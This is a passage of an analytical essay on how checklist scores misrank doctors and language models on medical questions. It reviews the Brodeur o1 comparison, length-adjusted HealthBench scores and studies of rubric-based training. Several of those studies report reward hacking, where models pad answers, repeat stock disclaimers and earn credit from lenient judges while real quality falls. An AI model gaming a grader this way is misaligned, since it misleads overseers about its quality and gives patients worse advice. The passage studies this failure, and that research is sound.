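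The ranking of experts below novices is the part of the examination finding that does not apply to language models. Doctors become experts by seeing patients, and the usual explanation is that they learn along the way which questions they can skip. Language models do not develop this way. A more capable model may know more medicine and also include more of it in its answers, which would raise its checklist score. On HealthBench, GPT-4o scored twice as high as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo by OpenAI's figures, which is the order most people would expect. The studies of doctors can't predict whether checklists rank models wrongly, so testing this requires comparing checklist scores with experts' judgments of the same models' answers.

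### Points for presence

A different part of the argument does carry over, because it depends on how checklists add up points and not on how doctors think. Take any answer $A$, and let $B$ be the same answer with extra material added. Suppose that every criterion has positive points and asks only whether something is present. Whatever $A$ contains, $B$ contains too, so for every criterion $j$

$$z_j(B) \ge z_j(A), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad S(B) \ge S(A)$$

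If a checklist only awards points, adding irrelevant material to an answer can't lower its score. An expert giving an overall rating, however, can mark the answer down for burying its main point. Negative criteria let a checklist penalize additions too, but only the kinds it specifies.

The same arithmetic applies to an interview, where Hodges and colleagues complained of checklists that "simply count questions". Chumley describes two students who see a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and vision changes because something the patient said suggests migraine. The other asks the same questions as part of a routine used with every patient. Both get the points, although a physician watching could see that only the first was reasoning about headaches.

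A model's reply can produce the same problem. It may include questions about nausea and vision because they would help to identify migraine, or because the model attaches the same list of 15 symptoms to every answer about pain. A criterion that requires only a mention of nausea is met in both cases. The criterion could also require an explanation of why the symptom matters, which is easier to check in a text than in an interview, but a model might learn to attach a standard explanation as well.

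Even an item meant to measure reasoning can reward the number of answers given. *Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT* describes a scoring scheme that gave 3 points for naming at least three possible diagnoses, 2 points for naming two, and 1 point for naming one or none. A candidate who confidently named only the right diagnosis would get the same score as one who named nothing. The item is even less informative about a chatbot's reasoning, because a chatbot can add a third possibility to any answer in a few words, while a junior resident has at least had to think of it while dealing with the patient.

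### Playing to the list

Students change their behaviour to suit checklists. In *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations*, Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019) filmed 12 students in 21 simulated consultations while a clinician sat in on each one and filled in a checklist. The researchers then watched the recordings with the students and asked what they had been thinking. The practice session did not count towards the students' results, but many treated it as an examination.

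Volunteers in the study by Witheridge and colleagues tried to work out what the checklist contained. One was "pretty sure" that the mark sheet required the names of the patient's pills. Another, given a heart tracing, assumed that it must show something abnormal because it had been included. Some paid more attention to asking questions than to interpreting the answers. Witheridge and colleagues describe this attitude as "ticking boxes" instead of actively reasoning about the diagnosis. The study is evidence that this happens, but it included only 12 volunteers from one medical school, so it can't show how common it is.

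Training puts much more pressure on a model to score well than the examination put on students. The students had to guess what would earn points and received feedback after a handful of consultations. A model trained with a checklist reward can learn what earns points without seeing the list, because training reinforces high-scoring answers over thousands of questions. Students also have reasons to do the job well that don't depend on the mark sheet, such as wanting to be good doctors. In a model's training, such considerations affect the reward only if somebody has included them in the criteria or added a separate signal for them. A loophole that a few students might exploit could therefore become a habit in all of a model's answers.

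Replacing the checklist with an overall rating would not remove this pressure. One student recalled thinking she should keep asking questions to "make it look like you know what you are doing". She was trying to impress the clinician in the room, who would have been there with or without a checklist. A model trained on doctors' overall ratings could also learn to sound competent, particularly if the doctors read its answers as quickly as the clinicians on MedArena did.

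## What checklist scores show when models are compared with doctors

Researchers have also given models and doctors the same written cases and graded both against a checklist. In the best-known comparison, the model scored more than twice as high as the doctors. Such a lead could come from better clinical decisions or from longer answers that mention more checklist items.

### Six experiments

The comparison comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). It tested OpenAI's o1-preview in five experiments and the finished o1 model in a sixth. Both models date from late 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

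| Task | Cases | Measure | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | 143 | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | 78.3% | Compared on 101 cases only |
| Writing up clinical reasoning | 20, in four stages | Perfect score on a 10-point scale | 78 of 80 | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 5 | Median checklist score | 89% | 34% |
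| Diagnosing unpublished cases | 6 | Median checklist score | 97% | 74% |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | Closeness to reference values | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more variable |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 76 | Correct or very close diagnosis in a list of up to five, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

Attending physicians, who have finished their training, earned perfect scores for written reasoning more often than residents did (35% against 22%), so this scale did not favor less experienced doctors as the psychiatric checklist had. The scale is the redesigned version of IDEA, the tool for rating clinical notes, and Jiang and colleagues point out that it measures how well someone writes down their reasoning. The model's nearly perfect record therefore shows that it writes good notes, but not how good the reasoning behind them was.

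### The management cases

The widest gap, 89% against 34%, came from five cases about what to do next for a patient. Brodeur and colleagues took the cases and the doctors' scores from an earlier randomized trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In that trial, 92 doctors worked through the cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only web searches and medical reference works. The cases came from a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer, and a panel of five people refined the checklist for each one.

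The median score was 34% for doctors without GPT-4, 41% for doctors with it and 42% for GPT-4 alone. On the same questions, o1-preview later had a median score of 89%.

Goh and colleagues made the checklists as thorough as they could and gave points for every answer the panel considered reasonable. They explain that a higher score reflects a more comprehensive answer, and that no particular score separates good care from bad. The doctors' score of 34% therefore does not mean that they handled two-thirds of each case badly.

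*Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, and its supplement includes one full checklist. It covers the case of a 72-year-old woman who develops short episodes of an irregular heart rhythm after gallbladder surgery. Of the 23 points, 7 are for four direct decisions: whether to start a blood thinner, which one, whether to send her home with a heart monitor, and what type. The other 16 are for tests and treatments to add, factors to consider, and uses for the monitor's results. A doctor who made all four decisions as the panel wanted and wrote nothing else would score 30%.

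The supplement also prints two doctors' answers, one of about 480 words that scored 21 and one of about 100 words that scored 8. The shorter answer advised against the blood thinner that the panel wanted, so it lost points for that decision as well as for brevity.

The checklist limits the credit for some lists, for instance by counting no more than two of three further tests, but it deducts nothing for errors. GPT-4's sample answer refers to the woman's mild chronic kidney disease, which the case never mentions, and no checklist item penalizes this error.

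### The case that the model won by listing

The most detailed criticism is allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which *Science* also published as an eLetter, an online comment on the article. It examines another management case, a patient with unexplained weight loss. The first question offers 19 points across 22 items, including one point for a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis and one for screening for food insecurity. Needless or wrong tests lose no points, so a model that lists everything will collect most of the points, while a doctor who orders only the few tests that matter can't.

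Such scoring can be lenient, as one of the published hospital cases shows. Two physicians graded the model's plans for further tests as unhelpful (0), helpful (1) or exactly right (2). They scored o1-preview's plan for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease as helpful, although it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy "if indicated", and consultations with four kinds of specialist. The plan also listed one blood test, complement levels, twice.

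The scale for this task doesn't penalize extra tests, but Brodeur and colleagues reported no doctors' scores for the task, so it can't explain a lead over doctors. A long list also didn't guarantee credit. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), includes a plan of 20 tests that scored zero because it left out the one that mattered, a blood ammonia test.

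The eLetter makes a similar point about diagnosis. In 101 of the published cases, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and somewhere in its top ten 81.2% of the time, so listing more than one possibility raised its score by about 15 percentage points. However, Brodeur and colleagues report that the model beat the doctors on both measures.

Another objection is that five of the six experiments relied on earlier studies for any comparison with doctors. In the management experiment, the doctors had worked on the same cases as o1-preview, although a summary by allenlimd says the cases were different. But two physicians who had not graded the original trial scored o1-preview's answers, and Brodeur and colleagues compared the results with the old scores. If the new graders were more generous, that accounts for some of the 55-point gap. Having the same people grade a mixture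 of old and new answers would have removed this doubt.

### How much length could explain

Goh and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that doctors using GPT-4 might have scored better "merely through verbosity alone". They tested this before publishing the trial in *Nature Medicine*. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points out of 100 for every 100 characters. After they adjusted for length, the advantage of doctors with GPT-4 over doctors without it fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 (95% interval 0.7 to 6.7).

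Length explained a little under half of that advantage. Adjusting for it may also have removed credit that the doctors deserved, because some of the extra text presumably raised points worth considering. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* argues that its checklists reward appropriate answers more than exhaustive ones, because each question has a maximum score. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's statement that a higher score means a more comprehensive answer.

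The trial did not report a similar adjustment for GPT-4 alone, and Brodeur and colleagues' statistical comparison had no term for length. But the trial's figure gives a rough idea of how much length could matter. After allowing for differences between cases, o1-preview scored 48.4 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. At 0.3 points per 100 characters, its answers would have to be longer by

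$$\frac{48.4}{0.3} \times 100 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ characters}$$

for length to account for the whole lead. That is more than 2,500 extra words per case. HealthBench Professional's deduction is almost the same as the trial's rate, at 2.9 points per 1,000 characters. At the steeper rate for the hard subset of HealthBench, 7.8 points, about 6,200 extra characters would be enough, which is easier to imagine.

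These are extrapolations from other writers and other tests, and a bare list scores more points per character than a doctor's explanation. Length may explain much of the gap on the management cases, but the estimate still suggests it is unlikely to explain all of it.

GPT-4's much lower score in the original trial doesn't settle whether a chatbot can outscore doctors by listing. GPT-4 averaged 43.7% and the doctors working without it averaged 35.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But GPT-4's sample answer about the woman with the irregular heart rhythm has only about 320 words, fewer than the high-scoring doctor's. The doctors also had just an hour for up to five cases, and those without GPT-4 spent an average of eleven and a half minutes on each.

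The trial gives another reason not to treat points as a measure of judgment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but there was no noticeable reduction in dangerous advice. Raters thought that 7.7% of the answers from doctors with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the answers from doctors without it.

### Tests with less room for lists

If the model leads mainly because it lists more items, its lead should shrink on tasks where a longer answer earns no extra points. allenlimd finds this pattern across the experiments, but the evidence is weaker than the eLetter suggests.

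The six unpublished cases are the best example, because everyone had to follow a fixed format: three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The model led by an estimated 20.2 points, but the lead was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.4 to 40.9). Six cases were too few to tell whether the model had no advantage or a very large one.

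The eLetter also mentions "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor should consider at the start. The model included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors included. This result fits the listing explanation poorly, since a longer list would catch more of them. The lack of a significant difference may reflect the small sample, with 18 or fewer responses in each group.

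Lists play no part in estimating probabilities, because the answer is a number. Both o1-preview and the clinicians made some very large errors. In a case about a possible urinary infection, the true probability after a positive test was at most 8.3%, but the median estimate was 90% for o1-preview and 80% for the clinicians. Still, in the results printed in the earlier version of the paper, the model's average error was smaller than the clinicians' on 11 of 12 estimates, all except this one.

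Jiang and colleagues describe another test of this kind, by McCoy and colleagues, with 750 questions about how much a new finding should change one's opinion of a diagnosis. Models designed to reason at length did much worse on it than on multiple-choice examinations. They tended to make drastic changes when a small change, or none, was right. Experts need this ability to decide which question to ask a patient next, and a checklist of things to mention doesn't measure it.

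### Diagnoses in the emergency department

The emergency department experiment is the fairest comparison in the paper, since the model and the doctors worked from the same records and had the same graders. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency department. Two attending physicians in internal medicine and the o1 model each read the text of every patient's record as it stood at three points and listed the likely diagnoses.

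Software put the lists into a common format and cut each one to at most five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one physician answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
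| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Each figure is the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The model's lists met this standard for nine more of the 76 patients than the better physician's lists did at triage, and for two more at admission.

The eLetter describes these as cases in which the correct diagnosis came first, but it could appear anywhere in the list. The limit of five reduces the advantage of listing more possibilities but doesn't remove it, because a doctor who named two had fewer chances to be right than a model that named five. There is still much less room to gain from listing more than on a question with 22 items, and the model's lead at triage is good evidence that it was better at diagnosis from limited text.

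allenlimd emphasizes that the lead shrank as more information became available. One likely reason is that the later records contained other doctors' conclusions. By the time of admission, the file included the admitting doctor's own assessment and plan, so the last comparison was a weaker test of independent diagnosis than the first.

The experiment also can't support the result on the management cases, because it didn't require anyone to decide how to manage a patient. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to produce second opinions on diagnosis, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Emergency doctors often have to choose a treatment, or decide whether a patient can go home, before they know the diagnosis.

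Models can also err by listing too little. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Rao and colleagues that tested 21 leading models on 29 cases. The models did worst at the early stages of diagnosis and tended to settle on one explanation when they should have kept several open. A checklist that gives points for naming alternatives would at least detect that fault.

### Covering an item and getting it right

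In *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items but were often wrong about them. The benchmark has 11 writing tasks, such as summarizing a legal case, writing a clinical note or explaining a diagnosis. For each item on a task's checklist, one language model extracted what the answer said about it, and a second model compared this with what an expert's reference answer said.

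The comparison runs in both directions. Recall, $R$, is the share of items for which the answer contains everything in the reference. Precision, $P$, is the share for which the reference contains everything in the answer. The final score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, and the answer lists a clot, pneumonia and heart failure as possibilities. The item counts towards recall but not precision. An answer that hedged like this on every item would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0, so its $F_1$ would be 0. The answer about the clot would get full marks on an ordinary checklist that required only a mention of it.

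Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models, and the best had an average $F_1$ of only 26.8%. The models' coverage scores were higher, which suggests that a coverage score can make an answer look much closer to an expert's than it is.

The scoring is strict and counts a correct detail against precision if the expert left it out, so the low $F_1$ doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the content was false. The average also covers fields as different as law and chemistry. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may well be more accurate, but a checklist that records only coverage would not show whether they are.

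### Scores adjusted for length

Some developers now correct their medical scores for answer length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models in July, explains that a developer could otherwise raise scores by making answers longer without making them safer or more useful. The company acknowledges that extra length is sometimes worthwhile because it adds valuable information.

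On the original HealthBench, OpenAI deducts about 6 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The adjustment changes the order of OpenAI's own models on this test:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
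| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

After adjustment for length, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last, and GPT-5.6 Sol rises from last to second. Without the adjustment, OpenAI's models would seem to have got worse at answering health questions over several releases, when they had mostly started writing shorter answers. Length can't explain the improvement on HealthBench Professional, where, before adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 and GPT-5.1 scored 48.0 with answers about 50% longer.

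Adjusting for length can also change which company's model ranks higher. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional by 67.9 to 62.4 before adjustment and trails it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards. The adjusted scores imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. Claude would have stayed ahead if the deduction had been below roughly 2.4 points per 1,000 characters instead of 2.9.

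Researchers can estimate how much to deduct for length by asking models for shorter and longer answers to the same questions and measuring how the scores change. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this for its own test and reports adjusted scores beside the unadjusted ones. It also gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, and the length adjustment can't raise that score. But the deduction is based on the average effect of length, so it is the same for 500 characters of stock lifestyle advice as for 500 characters explaining when to call an ambulance.

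Developers can tune a system's answers to suit a length adjustment. OpenAI says that it does not tell its models about the penalty in their prompts. *MDIA* (2026), by contrast, instructed its system of several cooperating AI agents to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never drug doses or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. In earlier results, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because they left out content that the checklist required.

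## What training on a medical checklist does to answers

A model's checklist score can rise during training without its answers getting better for patients. The judge may give points for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or it may score every criterion correctly while the answer gets worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published an experiment designed to distinguish these two failures. Three of them had helped develop the method they were criticizing, through their work on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

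### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained one set of copies on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions. Every question had its own checklist from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. As in Gunjal and colleagues' method, the model wrote 16 answers to each question.

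In each subject, one copy of the model trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another trained with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results as a panel.

The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria when grading the untrained model's medical answers, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1%. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria, compared with 4.8% for the strong one. Weak judges are still common because they cost less. For example, *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a small judge that agreed with doctors less often than GPT-4.1 did.

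### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer the same 300 test questions and looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

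Here $N_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is newly credited, and $J_j$ is 1 if the whole panel says the answer doesn't meet it.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end almost two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the panel thought the answers had not met. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points when larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge.

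The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because mistakes make up more of the new credit once a model runs out of real improvements to make. But the panel's score for the medical model trained with the weak judge also rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising.

HealthBench, which was not used in training, gave a similar result. The same model's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell by about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that the scores given by stronger judges on unfamiliar questions peaked and then fell while the training score kept rising.

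A developer who watches only the training score would therefore not know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the checklist. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

In this test, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the medical checklists, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without them. The model could evidently produce most of the required content once it was given a list of what to include.

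### How the judges went wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of 53,447 mistaken credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The table illustrates all three with invented answers, using one criterion from the medical checklists. The criterion requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and so dilutes the blood.

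| Type of error | Share | An answer that might wrongly get the point |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cell mass, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| The judge credits something the answer never states | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy and leaves the judge to supply the reason |
| The judge accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Says that pregnancy uses up the mother's iron, which is another cause of anaemia |

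The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

A credit counts as mistaken in these figures if the panel rejected it, but the panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. The panel members therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the strong judge they were checking, and some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion should at least limit those mistakes.

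### Points that survive deletion

In October 2026, a second team reported a more extreme version of this failure in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). They use "vacuous credit" to mean points that a judge gives when the required information or action is completely missing from the answer. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The checklist requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking or giving a schedule, and the judge still gives it the point.

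To measure how much the judges relied on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had been credited in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o mini still gave the point 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements that didn't help meet the criterion, the judges gave the point 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit surprisingly little. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of that content in some answers, but this would have to have happened very often to explain the results.

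One mistaken point can reverse what the model learns from an answer, because training compares answers to the same question with each other. Suppose 16 answers average 0.50, and one of them deserves 0.46 but gets 0.54. Its score is above average, so training makes answers like it more likely when it should make them less likely.

The studies so far show that judges' mistakes and disappointing answers occur together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect directly by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench. Ordinary checklist training raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with an added bonus for self-praise lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

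Bonuses for particular words or for blessing the user did less harm, leaving the scores at 44.4 and 43.2. The model never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular format. The only deliberate difference between these runs was the bonus, so they are good evidence that a judge's bias can make answers worse. But the researchers chose the size of the bonus, and real judges' biases may be weaker.

### A higher score for a worse answer

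The checklist itself may also be incomplete, which even a perfect judge would not fix. To study this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel made each comparison twice, once with the checklist and once without it.

Three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 questions with a clear majority both times, most judges favored the trained model when they used the checklist and the untrained model when they didn't.

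In *Eat Your Precision*, a separate team (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on the same medical checklists with a different judge and got an even more lopsided result. When GPT-5.4 judged answers without a checklist, it chose the trained model's answer only 3.1% of the time. The average answer had grown from 2,432 characters to 9,195.

Both teams also had judges rate the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the checklist. The table shows how much the ratings changed with training. Its first two columns cover the same trained model on two sets of questions.

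| Quality | Mahmoud and colleagues, RubricHub | Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench | Ryu and colleagues, RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 | −1.13 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.90 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 | −4.44 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.48 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 | −1.65 |

An answer printed by Ryu and colleagues illustrates these numbers. Someone with a cough that comes and goes with the weather asks whether allergies can cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answers reasonably, wishes the reader well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a list of emergency symptoms, signs off again and starts a more detailed version of the same answer. By the time the text breaks off, it has recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times. This repetition could not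 lower the score on a checklist of things to mention.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their result could have come from an unlucky run. That now seems unlikely, because Ryu's team found the same pattern and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a preference for the untrained model across three training runs.

It is less certain that doctors would agree with these judges, which were all language models. The judges' instructions may also have biased the result. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to score an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one, and Ryu's team used the same instructions. Clinicians on MedArena had no such instructions and tended to choose the longer of two answers, though perhaps not because of its length.

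*ResidencyRL* trained a different model on simulated consultations scored with checklists. Clinicians compared the trained model with the version of Gemini 3.5 Flash it started from, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model's management plan in 75.3% of 97 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash was a much stronger starting model, and it learned in conversations with simulated patients instead of by writing single replies. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that doctors will dislike models trained with checklists.

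The two failures are also harder to separate than they appear from the experiment's design. GPT-5.4's ratings of the medical answers' overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. Better judging therefore prevented more than half of the decline. The strong judge also made mistakes, which may account for some of the remaining decline, and an incomplete checklist may account for the rest.

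### What the checklists gave points for

Mahmoud and colleagues think the incomplete checklists did harm because they listed many things an answer should include and few it should avoid. It is fairly easy to list the facts, warnings and formatting that an answer should contain, but much harder to foresee every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria into these groups. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the points and criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%, while the rest fitted neither group. On HealthBench the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

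The next table shows the share of available points the medical model earned in each category before and after training with the strong judge.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of all points | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
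| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correct content | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The model improved most on disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which can be nearly the same in every answer. Disclaimers carried 8.4% of the points but accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain. This fits the argument that training favours the points that are easiest to earn. However, nearly half of the gain came from specific statements, many of which were presumably medical facts that belonged in the answer.

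Under these weights, the model also had little to gain by cutting its faults. After training, it earned about half of the 8.6 points out of 100 for avoiding listed faults. Avoiding all of them would have added about 4 points, as much as meeting another 5% of the presence criteria.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different points in training, so that differences in difficulty between questions would not distort the results. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting more of the criteria about faults was not correlated with length.

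The share of claims that were false, though, was unrelated to how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01). This suggests that the trained model made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The correctness ratings depended on the number of false claims. One or two meant a rating of about 5, while five or more could mean a 1. If an answer with 20 claims, 2 of them false, grew as much as the average answer did and kept the same error rate, it would contain five or six false claims and could drop to the bottom of the scale. That may be a fair way to rate medical advice, since a patient could act on any of the errors, but a lower rating doesn't mean that training reduced the model's medical knowledge.

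These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They suggest that the effects were smaller on HealthBench because its criteria are more balanced. This balance can't explain why overall quality fell by only 0.24 there, because the model had not trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges who rated quality didn't see them. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench questions lengthened less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

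Changing the reward is a better way to test the explanation. When Ryu and colleagues gave more weight to the criteria about faults, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model 8.5% of the time, up from 3.1%, and the answers were almost as long as before. The added weight may have been too small. It may also be that no weighting would help much, if the listed faults are not the ones the model commits.

Their own method worked much better. It rewards both the share of checklist points an answer earns and the share of its sentences that are correct and needed for the checklist. The average length fell to 3,533 characters, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model 68.0% of the time. The answers earned slightly fewer checklist points, 32.5% compared with 35.7%. GPT-5.4 judged answers on much the same qualities that the new reward measured, which favours the method. Even so, the result supports the idea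 that answers grew longer because there was no penalty for adding material.

False statements often cost nothing either. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, point out that ordinary scoring gives zero both to an answer that omits a fact and to one that gets it wrong. A model that isn't sure might as well guess. They tried a reward of 1 for a correct statement, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is then

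$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

so guessing pays only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. In otherwise matched training runs, this reward raised the average score on six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5.

One of the six tests, PubMedQA, asks questions about medical research with definite answers, so the length of a reply can't affect the score much. The untrained model scored 76.4 on it. Training with ordinary checklist scoring lowered this to 64.8, and adding the penalty for wrong statements brought it back up to 71.6. But ordinary checklist training raised the score on four of the other five tests, so it did not make the model worse at medicine in general. Zhu and colleagues also trained each version only once.

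Checklist training doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones and used those that suited each question as the reward. Some criteria deducted points for faults. Answers did not get longer, and in some settings they got shorter. The training covered tasks such as summarizing a patient's records, where there may be less to gain from adding material. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can write short answers and still take shortcuts, such as using stock phrases or adding too many disclaimers.

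## Whether the fault lies in the criteria, the judge or the sum

Mahmoud and colleagues traced the damage from checklist training to judges that give undeserved points and to criteria that leave too much out. In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributed most of the damage to the step that adds up the points. If that is right, developers could keep their existing checklists and change only how they turn the judge's verdicts into a score.

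### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions from RubricHub, the collection Mahmoud's team had used. Another language model, Doubao-mini, judged the answers during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the finished models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was their score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness was their score on the narrower version of HealthBench, which has 34 criteria, none of which were used in training, describing critical behaviours that physicians agreed on.

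Over three training runs, additive scoring raised the 4B model's average coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. When the researchers repeated the experiment and tested the model during training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

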